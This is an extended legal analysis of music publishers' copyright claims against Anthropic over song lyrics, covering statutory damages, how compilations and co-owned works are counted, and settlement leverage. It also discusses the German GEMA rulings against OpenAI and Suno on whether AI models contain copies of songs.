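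This could matter to the torrenting claim in *Concord II*. A publisher that belonged to the class and didn't opt out has released its piracy and training claims over the listed book. Anthropic could raise that release as a defence for particular songbooks. The publishers could reply that a settlement over a book doesn't release claims over separately registered songs whose owners were never in the class. That reply seems strong for a mixed collection.

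### Statutory damages and registration

Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. The minimum falls to $200 if the defendant had no reason to think it was infringing. Either side can have a jury choose the amount. Alsup described $750 as the most common award, and the *Bartz* settlement pays about four times that amount.

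Anthropic has raised innocent infringement as a defense in *Concord I*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic raises 20 affirmative defenses* (2025). That defense would be especially hard to sustain for pirated songbooks, because a defendant generally can't rely on it after having access to published copies with a copyright notice. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say the books Anthropic torrented typically carried a warning against copying.

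Owners can claim these sums and recover legal fees only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. Owners of American works must also register before they can sue. If an owner registers within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the details on the certificate are correct. Alsup built these rules into the class definition so that every member could claim statutory damages.

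The publishers say they have registered all the songs they list, but their right to statutory damages also depends on when they registered them. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that an owner who registers after a continuing series of infringements has begun can't claim statutory damages for the later ones. If Anthropic first trained on a song in 2021 and the publisher registered it in 2023, Anthropic could argue that training a new Claude model on the same song in 2025 continued the earlier infringement. The publishers would answer that each model involves new copying from a new dataset. The dispute should affect few famous older songs, because their owners usually registered them decades ago.

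The law allows one award per work in each action, however many times the defendant infringed it. If Anthropic torrented a song, trained on it and reproduced it for a thousand users, the publisher receives only one award in that suit. Adding Amodei and Mann as defendants doesn't multiply the award for torrenting if they are jointly liable with Anthropic for the same infringement.

Under that rule, a song involved in both torrenting and training would have earned one award if Judge Lee had let the publishers add the torrenting claims to *Concord I*. Anthropic kept those claims out, so they are now in a separate suit, and the publishers could ask for two awards for any song that appears in both suits. Anthropic would call that double recovery, and a jury could reduce the second award to reflect the first.

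### From $15 million to $3 billion

The table multiplies the number of songs in the two original *Concord* complaints by four possible awards.

| Works | $750 each | $3,000 each, the *Bartz* rate | $30,000 each | $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord I*: 499 | $374,250 | $1.5 million | $15.0 million | $74.85 million |
| *Concord II*, torrenting: 714 | $535,500 | $2.1 million | $21.4 million | $107.1 million |
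| *Concord II*, training and outputs: 20,517 | $15.4 million | $61.6 million | $615.5 million | $3.08 billion |

The publishers estimate damages in *Concord II* at "more than $3 billion", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over 'brazen' copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs* (2026). This estimate assumes that they win on every song, all the infringement was wilful, and the jury awards the maximum for each one. At the *Bartz* rate, they would receive about 2% as much.

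Complete Music Update says all 20,517 songs were downloaded from piracy sites, but the complaint lists only 714 for torrenting. The publishers' strongest precedent, Alsup's refusal to excuse the pirated library, therefore helps them mainly with those 714, and the rest of the $3 billion depends on the claims about training and outputs. If Lee finds that training on lyrics is fair use and the publishers can't revive any dismissed output claim, the maximum on the original lists falls to $107.1 million.

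Wilfulness would also be harder to prove for training than for torrenting. A defendant that reasonably believes its copying is fair use isn't a wilful infringer, and Anthropic can point out that two federal judges have found training on books to be fair use. If a jury found that the training wasn't wilful, it could award at most $615.5 million for the 20,517 songs. The evidence about the pirate libraries is worse for Anthropic. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell quote Mann's description of LibGen as "sketchy AF" and an internal memo noting that recent books found on the web are often pirated.

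Juries sometimes award large sums over many songs. The $1 billion verdict against Cox came to about $99,830 for each of 10,017 works. It was overturned on appeal, so the publishers can cite it only as evidence of what a jury might do.

Anthropic has also pleaded that excessive statutory damages would violate its constitutional right to due process. The usual test, from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), is whether the penalty is so severe that it is wholly disproportionate to the offence. The Ninth Circuit applied it to a total of $925 million in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about 1.85 million unwanted phone calls. It held that a total can be unconstitutional even if the amount for each violation is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether this total was. The decision would help Anthropic most against an award in the billions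 for training, particularly if the publishers could prove little actual loss. It wouldn't help much against an award of a few million dollars for torrented songbooks.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell argue that even a $1.5 billion settlement failed to deter Anthropic, given its reported $2 trillion valuation. Deterrence is a legitimate purpose of statutory damages, and a jury may consider a defendant's wealth. But Anthropic did the torrenting in 2021 and 2022, before it had paid anyone, so those downloads can't show that the settlement failed to deter it. The publishers' better evidence is the training of newer Claude models, which Anthropic says is lawful.

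### A songbook with 100 songs

The sums for torrenting could fall much further because, under section 504(c)(1), "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". A compilation includes a collection of separate works, such as a songbook. If Anthropic torrented a book of 100 songs, the range of awards would depend on whether the book counted as one work or 100.

| Award | The songbook is one work | Each song is a work |
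|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $75,000 |
| *Bartz* rate | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Wilful maximum | $150,000 | $15 million |

At the *Bartz* rate, a single award would come to $30 per song. If the 714 torrented songs in *Concord II* came from 100 songbooks, one award per book would cut the maximum for wilful infringement from $107.1 million to $15 million.

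Federal appeals courts disagree about when to apply the sentence. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered how the owner had issued the works. The plaintiffs had issued their songs on two albums, so the court counted two works, even though the defendants had sold individual tracks. It rejected an exception for songs with a value of their own because the statute doesn't contain one.

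The same court has allowed more awards when someone other than the copyright owner put the collection together. In *WB Music v. RTV Communication Group* (2006), an infringer had put 13 songs on seven CDs, and the court allowed 13 awards. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it also allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had released individually as well as on albums. The Fifth Circuit was stricter in *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications* (2024). It overturned an award of $46.8 million for 1,403 recordings because the jury should have counted recordings from one album as a single work, even if the labels also sold them separately. That case involved the kind of secondary liability that the Supreme Court later narrowed in *Cox*, but the reasoning about albums doesn't depend on that kind of liability.

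Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, which asks whether each part has independent economic value. In *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting* (1997), the court counted 440 television episodes as 440 works, although stations licensed them as series. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2023), a later ruling in the property photograph case, it treated 2,700 photographs as separate works even though the owner had registered them in groups.

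Most songs in a songbook should pass that test easily. Publishers license them one at a time for films, recordings and lyric sites, and shops sell sheet music for single songs. Under current law in California, the publishers therefore have the better argument that 100 songs qualify for 100 awards. Anthropic's best hope would be to persuade a higher court to adopt the stricter reading. The plain wording of the statute supports that reading, as does a 1976 committee report in which Congress explained that the parts of a compilation count as one work for damages even though they are independent works for other purposes.

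The publishers can also argue that songs with different owners should count as separate works. *The Beatles Complete Scores*, one of the books Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell say Anthropic torrented, includes "Twist and Shout", which the Beatles recorded but did not write. If the whole book counted as one work, unrelated owners would have to share an award, and each owner's share would depend on how many other songs the editor had included. The publishers licensed songs for such books, but they didn't combine their catalogues into a single product as the *Bryant* plaintiffs did. Still, section 504(c)(1) doesn't mention ownership, and Anthropic can argue that Congress would have written an exception if it had wanted one.

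The rule matters much less for the training claims. A developer collects lyrics from websites one page at a time, and Anthropic itself combined them into a training dataset. Under *WB Music*, an infringer can't reduce the number of awards by making its own compilation. The publishers also say Anthropic torrented some sheet music as separate files, which wouldn't raise the question of whether a compilation counts as one work. In August 2025 the *Concord* publishers alleged that LibGen contained more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025).

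### Songs with several owners

Pop songs often have several writers, each with a different publisher, so the number of songs in a suit overstates what the plaintiffs own. A co-owner can sue without the others, but the song remains one work. The 1976 committee report says that awards don't multiply with the number of owners.

The two groups of publishers that claim "Eye of the Tiger" would share one award if they were in the same lawsuit, but they are in separate suits, and the statute limits awards only within a single action. The Second Circuit's decision in *Edward B. Marks Music v. Jerry Vogel Music* (1944) suggests a way to avoid paying twice. It held that a co-owner suing alone could recover only its own part of the damages. Under that rule, two publishers with half a song each would receive at most $75,000 apiece.

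The rule could greatly reduce the total in *Concord II*. If the publishers owned 60% of the average listed song, the $3.08 billion maximum would fall to about $1.85 billion. The publishers may argue that the law sets one sum per work and doesn't require a court to reduce it for a partial owner. Lee could then award the full amount and leave the other owners to claim their shares from the plaintiffs.

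Co-ownership also complicates a settlement. Under US law, one co-owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence for the whole work and share the fee with the others. In principle, Anthropic could get one publisher's permission for future use of a song even if another publisher objected. Music publishers normally avoid this by licensing only their own shares, and their contracts may forbid anything else. A licence from one owner wouldn't cancel the others' claims for past infringement, as the Second Circuit held in *Davis v. Blige* (2007).

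### How each side bargains

The *Bartz* authors had a strong piracy claim, but their class was vulnerable on appeal. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review Alsup's certification, and both sides had finished briefing that request when they settled. Without the class, most authors would have had no practical way to sue. If Anthropic had lost at the trial set for December 2025, it would have owed at least $362 million for the listed books, and up to $72 billion if the infringement was wilful. The "trillion dollar" damages that Complete Music Update mentions would require $150,000 for each of the seven million files, most of which never qualified.

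The publishers don't need class certification, but their piracy claim is worth far less than the book authors' claim. Minimum statutory damages for the 714 torrented songs are $535,500, and no large developer would pay $1 billion to avoid that. Complete Music Update presumes that the publishers hope the new piracy claims will push Anthropic into a huge settlement like the book authors'. The piracy allegations may hurt Anthropic with a jury, but the financial pressure comes mostly from the training and output claims, where the law is much less settled.

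A class settlement lets a developer resolve many owners' claims at once, which a deal with one publisher can't do. By paying the *Bartz* class, Anthropic ended most of the dispute over 482,460 books, apart from the few whose owners opted out. If it settled with Universal, it would still face Sony, Warner Chappell, BMG and Round Hill, each free to hold out for better terms. The last publisher to settle therefore has considerable leverage. Anthropic also has a reason not to pay the first one too much, since the others would treat that price as a starting point.

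Publishers can also bargain for things that a class can't easily obtain. Some *Bartz* objectors wanted licensing schemes, credits in Claude's answers or the deletion of models, and Martínez-Olguín replied that these went beyond the scope of the settlement. A class settlement that licenses future uses is especially hard to get approved. A federal judge rejected the proposed Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because it would have let Google sell access to books whose owners had never agreed. A publisher can license its own catalogue, as several have done with music generators. Music Business Worldwide reports that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell also want the court to make Anthropic destroy infringing copies and account for Claude's training data. They could drop those demands in exchange for a continuing fee.

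That freedom also means less outside scrutiny. A judge had to find the *Bartz* settlement fair, and its terms, legal fees and amount per book are public. Music publishers can normally settle in private, without needing a judge to find the terms fair to anyone else.

### What songwriters would receive

Songwriters are not plaintiffs in the *Concord* suits or in the suit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, and what they receive from any award would depend on their contracts. Concord Music Group and the other plaintiffs in *Concord II* say they pay songwriters their "applicable share" of licensing income. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell say revenue is "typically shared". Both statements describe ordinary business, and neither commits a publisher to a particular division of damages.

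A traditional publishing contract gives the writer half the income. Under a co-publishing deal, the writer commonly receives about three-quarters. Under an administration deal, the publisher mainly collects money for a fee, and the writer receives 80% or more. Some contracts expressly divide the proceeds of lawsuits after costs. Others refer only to income from uses of the song, so the parties could disagree over whether damages count.

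Suppose one publisher owns all of a song by two songwriters and recovers $3,000 for it. If a third goes to legal costs and the songwriters have traditional contracts, each receives $500. A trade book's author in the *Bartz* settlement would get about $1,570 after costs under the default split. A songwriter who still owes the publisher part of an advance might receive no cash, because the publisher would first put the money towards that debt.

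A lump-sum settlement would be harder to divide. If Anthropic paid a publisher $50 million for past claims and a licence to its whole catalogue, the publisher would have to decide how much to credit to each song. It could divide the money equally among the songs in the lawsuit, or by streaming income, which would favour the writers of current hits. It might also treat part of the payment as a fee for the catalogue as a whole. Songwriters whose contracts cover only income from their own songs may have no claim to that part.

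Songwriters are absent from the suits, but many could sue for infringement, because someone who transfers a copyright in return for royalties is usually a "beneficial owner" with that right. A writer who created the song as an employee normally can't sue. Book authors who had transferred their copyrights for royalties belonged to the *Bartz* class alongside their publishers, and they could see what share the publisher had claimed and dispute it before any money went out. A songwriter who objects to how a publisher divides an Anthropic settlement would usually have to audit the publisher's accounts or sue it under the contract.

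## Composition claims in German courts

Songwriters are not plaintiffs in the *Concord* suits, but GEMA, the German music collecting society that represents them, has won two cases against AI developers. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI over lyrics in November 2025 and against Suno over tunes in July 2026. Both times it held that the developer's model contained copies of the songs.

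### How a collecting society can sue

A collecting society licenses works and enforces rights for many owners at once. A bar that plays music can't negotiate with every composer, so it buys one licence from GEMA, which divides the money among its members. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports a membership of more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. GEMA also represents over two million rights owners worldwide.

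Members transfer rights in their songs to GEMA by contract, so it can sue in its own name without asking a judge to certify a class. American book authors have no equivalent, because the Authors Guild campaigns for its members but doesn't hold their copyrights. But a GEMA judgment covers only the songs in the suit. The two cases concern nine lyrics and the music of six songs, far fewer works than the *Bartz* settlement covered. GEMA's other members benefit only if developers buy licences or GEMA sues again.

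GEMA also has to prove its rights song by song. It had writers and publishers sign supplementary agreements to remove any doubt over whether its standard contracts covered AI uses. Suno disputed GEMA's rights in all six songs (LG München I, 2026). The composer of "Daddy Cool" had died, so his daughter and his former manager signed under a power of attorney, and the court heard a witness on whether the composer meant it to remain valid after his death. One of the three writers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" never signed. German law lets a single co-author seek an injunction, so both songs stayed in the case, but GEMA claimed no damages for them.

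### The exception for text and data mining

German law has no general defence like fair use. It has a list of specific exceptions, and AI developers rely mainly on the one for text and data mining. This means the automated analysis of digital works to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception comes from Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Germany put into effect in section 44b of its Copyright Act. It allows a developer to copy works without payment on three main conditions:

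- **Lawful access:** the developer can lawfully reach the work, for example because it is freely available online or because the developer has a licence.
- **Purpose:** the developer makes the copies for text and data mining, and deletes them when it no longer needs them for that.
- **No opt-out:** the owner has not reserved the right to mine the work. For works online, an opt-out counts only if it is machine-readable.

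Copyright doesn't protect facts or patterns, so lawmakers saw little harm in copying a work only to extract them. Developers make a similar point in the United States when they say that a model learns how language works. But the opt-out lets European owners block this copying by objecting, which American owners can't do if training is fair use.

The form of the opt-out is still in dispute. GEMA put one in the legal notice on its website. Suno objected that the notice wasn't machine-readable and that nobody collecting songs from YouTube would find it there. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Hamburg gave developers some support in December 2025, when it held that the exception may cover the creation of a training dataset and that an owner's opt-out may not be machine-readable enough to take effect. The Munich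 court didn't need to settle the point in the Suno case, because it rejected the exception for other reasons.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA tested ChatGPT's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models with simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German hit by Kristina Bach. ChatGPT returned some lyrics exactly and others with small changes. GEMA sued over nine of them, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". Heuking's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) also mentions "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer.

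The court's reasoning on memorisation, which Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, summarises, ran roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT produced recognisable lyrics in answer to simple prompts.
2. The match between the originals and the answers was enough to prove that the model had memorised the lyrics, even without knowing exactly what OpenAI had trained it on.
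3. The lyrics were therefore physically fixed in the model, and a user could make them readable through the chatbot.
4. German copyright law treats that as reproduction.

OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. The court rejected this argument. Chance might produce a few lines of a love song, but almost certainly not whole passages of nine particular lyrics.

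The court applied the text and data mining exception only to assembling a dataset and converting it into a usable form. It held that copies in the finished model fell outside the exception because they play no part in preparing for analysis. OpenAI couldn't rely on implied consent either, since owners had no reason to expect that anyone would use their lyrics to train a language model.

The court considered this reading so clear that it saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. That seems overconfident, because in the Suno judgment the same court acknowledged that German legal scholars disagree about whether a model contains copies and whether the exception covers them.

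The court held OpenAI responsible for outputs because it controlled the process. Meese notes that responsibility could pass to a user who provoked an infringing answer, but not to one who had simply asked for a song. OpenAI has a better argument under American law, because under the *Dish Network* decision the customer who initiates a copy can be the one who legally makes it.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose how extensively it had used them and what it had earned, and compensate GEMA. It rejected only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the writers' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI has appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the dispute as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

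### *GEMA v. Suno*

The Suno case concerned music without words. GEMA sued over "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (the song whose lyrics were in the OpenAI case), "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". It did not claim any rights in the recordings. On 31 July 2026 the court found that Suno had infringed the compositions in four ways:

- It copied the songs in the United States to train its models.
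- It stored the songs within models on servers in Germany.
- It communicated the songs to the German public by offering those models and the app built on them.
- It reproduced recognisable versions of the songs in its outputs and communicated them to the public.

Suno ran its models partly on an outside company's servers in Germany because songs started playing sooner when the servers were close to customers. In April 2026, after the hearing, Suno said it no longer kept any models there. The court disregarded this statement because it came too late, and added that it would not have removed the risk of Suno repeating the infringement. A developer could still avoid the second infringement by keeping its servers outside Germany, but it could still be liable for what German users receive.

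#### What GEMA typed in

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno a song's original lyrics, its title and a general style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" for "Forever Young". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm, but Suno produced versions that followed the originals closely. The judges played the songs and Suno's versions in court and compared the notation.

Suno blamed the prompts for the output, arguing that the full lyrics fixed the number of syllables, the stresses and much of the melodic contour, which left the model little room to produce anything else. The court replied that the same words can fit entirely different tunes, at any speed and in any key. "Amazing Grace", for example, can be sung to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun". The lyrics identified the song GEMA had in mind but didn't contain its tune, so the tune must have come from the model.

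Suno's objection to the number of attempts was stronger. GEMA entered the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos", and submitted only the clearest match for each song. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities are the same each time. That is correct, and chance can't plausibly explain a long and distinctive melody even after 176 attempts. The results are therefore good evidence that the model had memorised the songs, but they are little help in estimating how often ordinary users got them.

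Because of that weakness, GEMA lost its claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand. The claim required that people be able to reach a work whenever they choose, and the court held that a song that might take 176 prompts to obtain doesn't meet that test. GEMA said it had received other infringing versions of the six songs but never gave them to the court. Losing this claim made little practical difference, because the court accepted GEMA's alternative claim that Suno had communicated the songs to the public in a broader sense.

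The court also held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs. According to Reed Smith, the court reasoned that Suno had trained the models on the songs and was responsible for the models' design and memorisation, and that the simple prompts had not determined the music.

#### Taking songs from YouTube

Suno had copied the songs from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a stream as a permanent file. Its software bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher, which makes stream-ripping harder. Each video has a visible web address, where people can play it, and a hidden one, where the file is stored. YouTube generates the hidden address with a formula that changes often.

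The court held that Suno therefore lacked lawful access to the songs, which ruled out the text and data mining exception even if it could otherwise have applied. YouTube lets people listen for free but uses the cipher to stop them from downloading. The cipher still counted as an effective protection although Suno had defeated it. LG München I observed that the law against circumventing protections would serve no purpose if it covered only those that could not be circumvented.

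This part of the ruling would not help much against a developer that had collected lyrics from open web pages. The court's main reason for rejecting the exception applies more widely. As in the OpenAI case, it held that copies that remain in a model are not made for text and data mining. It added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. On that view, a developer whose models memorise some of their training data would need licences even if it had obtained every song lawfully and no owner had opted out.

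Suno also relied on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. It argued that these duties would make no sense if developers needed a licence for everything they used. The court saw the duties as a way to help copyright owners enforce their rights, not as a replacement for permission.

### US fair use in a Munich court

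German courts rarely rule on copying in the United States. The Munich court based its jurisdiction on a provision that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, even if the infringements happened in different places. Lawmakers drafted the original version in the 1960s to deal with travelling event promoters who played music without a licence in one town after another. The court extended it to a company that infringed in two countries. Reed Smith points out that only collecting societies can use the rule, so Universal or Sony could not rely on it to sue in Munich over training in California.

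The court applied US law, including all four fair use factors, to the US training. It held that Suno's copying was not fair use because simple prompts had produced music substantially similar to the originals. The court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, on which Suno had relied, because the authors in those cases had not shown that the models reproduced their books or harmed the market for them. The judges added when explaining the ruling orally that Suno's service created competing music that could replace the originals.

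The distinction is sound up to a point, because both American judges left room for a different result on different evidence. But the Munich court seems to have quickly concluded from a few infringing outputs that the training itself was unfair. An American judge would probably give more weight to the new songs Suno's users create, which Suno claimed were the purpose of its training. The judge would also want to know how often users obtain copies. GEMA, citing forum posts and social media, said people regularly enter existing lyrics into Suno, while Suno said they do not.

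### What the court ordered

The court prohibited Suno from repeating the four infringements. Each violation can bring detention of up to six months or a fine of up to €250,000, which goes to the state. For the four songs on which GEMA had sought damages, the court ordered Suno to disclose the extent of its use and its revenue, and declared it liable to compensate GEMA, but did not set an amount. Germany has no equivalent of US statutory damages, so GEMA will have to base its claim on its own loss, Suno's profits or a reasonable licence fee. Suno therefore has much less to fear from a suit over a few songs than Anthropic has from *Concord II*, although GEMA could sue again over others.

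GEMA may enforce most of the orders before the case is over if it provides security, such as €150,000 for each part of the injunction. Once the judgment is final, it may also publish the ruling in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* newspaper at Suno's expense. On 7 September 2026, The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that the appeal deadline had not passed and that Suno was likely to appeal.

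Eight days before the ruling, GEMA launched a licensed dataset of about 178,000 sound files for training music generators, and it had already signed one customer. The dataset weakens the argument that developers can't practically license music, at least for a company that wants recordings in many styles, but it wouldn't help a company that wanted the lyrics of particular hits.

### Whether a model contains a copy

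Under EU law, a reproduction can take any form, and German courts ask whether someone has physically fixed a work in a way that people can perceive, directly or with equipment. A vinyl record qualifies because people can hear the music with a record player. The dispute is over whether a model's parameters, or weights, can contain a song in the same sense.

The Munich court compared AI models to compressed files. An MP3 file leaves out much of the original sound, mostly parts that people can't hear, but it is still a copy of the song. Some JPEG files scatter the information about the picture, so no single part of the file corresponds to a single part of the picture. By analogy, a model can contain a song even if the copy is imperfect and nobody can identify the parameters that hold it.

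Suno made three main objections:

1. **Capacity:** its models were far too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court said this was irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that the models had memorised six songs. A student who can't remember a whole library can still know a few poems by heart.
2. **No player:** an MP3 file needs a music player, and no "parameter player" exists for a model. The court replied that Suno's own music generator did the job.
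3. **No definite object:** Suno cited an EU ruling that the taste of a cheese is too subjective for copyright to protect. The court noted that the ruling concerned what counts as a work, not what counts as a copy, and that the case before it was about music and not spreadable cheese.

These answers are mostly convincing for a song that a model reproduces readily, but the comparison with an MP3 file works less well for a song that emerges only rarely. A music player produces the same song from the file every time, while Suno's model might need many attempts. If the probability is low enough, it seems odd to say the model contains the song. The Munich court didn't set a threshold. It held that memorisation doesn't depend on getting the same output each time, and that a copy can exist even if only someone with full access to the parameters could recover it.

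The English High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), decided a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy by making the model available there. English law forbids importing an "article" that the importer knows or has reason to believe is an infringing copy.

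Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article". But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it had never stored Getty's photographs and contained only what it had learned from them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The Munich and English rulings do conflict, but less than The Freelance suggests when it says that the Munich court "directly contradicted" the English one, because the courts had different evidence. GEMA proved that the models could reproduce particular songs. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain, and didn't try to prove that the model stored its photographs. An English court could follow Smith's reasoning and still find a copy in a model that reproduced a whole lyric on request. The deeper disagreement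 is over whether a model contains a copy of a song if it has learned the song's patterns well enough to reproduce it.

### Other European cases

The EU's Court of Justice may soon give German courts guidance in *Like Company*, a case from Hungary. It has to decide whether training a language model involves reproduction, whether the text and data mining exception can cover it, and whether a chatbot's answers can infringe press publishers' rights. The court held a hearing in March 2026, and Reed Smith expected an Advocate General, who advises the judges, to deliver an opinion on 3 September. The court's ruling will bind national courts on how to read EU law, so it could undermine or greatly strengthen both GEMA judgments.

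It also matters to Koda, the Danish collecting society that is suing Suno over compositions. A Danish court doesn't have to follow the Munich judgments, and Koda can't use the German rule that allowed a Munich court to consider Suno's training in the United States. But Denmark applies the same EU rules on reproduction and text and data mining. If the Court of Justice agrees with the Munich court about models, Koda will have a much easier case over songs that Suno has memorised.

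### What a US court could use

The German judgments don't bind any American court, and they establish nothing about Claude. The ruling on the text and data mining exception doesn't help Judge Lee, because US law has no such exception. On fair use, she has American decisions to work from and little reason to defer to a foreign court's reading of them. The finding about YouTube doesn't transfer directly either, because the US ban on bypassing a lock oneself covers only locks that control access to a work, not those that only prevent copying. Suno told the Munich court that the rolling cipher only prevents copying.

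The court's reasoning about copies is the most useful part for the music publishers. The German test is very close to the US Copyright Act's definition of a copy, which is an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, including "with the aid of a machine or device". The publishers could also point out that the court established memorisation by comparing outputs with the originals, as their own expert did in *Concord I*.

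Proving that a model contains copies of lyrics would achieve less in California than it did in Munich. Once the Munich court had found copies in the models and rejected the exceptions, Suno had no broader defence. In the United States, a court that found copies of lyrics in Claude would still have to decide whether fair use applied. In *Bartz*, Alsup found fair use even assuming that the model held copies.

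The finding could still affect what a court orders if a fair use defence fails. US judges can order infringing copies destroyed, so if a model is itself a copy, a copyright owner could ask for the model to be destroyed. Book authors might gain even more from the finding in cases against developers that let anyone download their models. If the Llama model that memorised much of a Harry Potter novel contains a copy of it, every download could count as distribution, even if no one prompts the model to reproduce the text.
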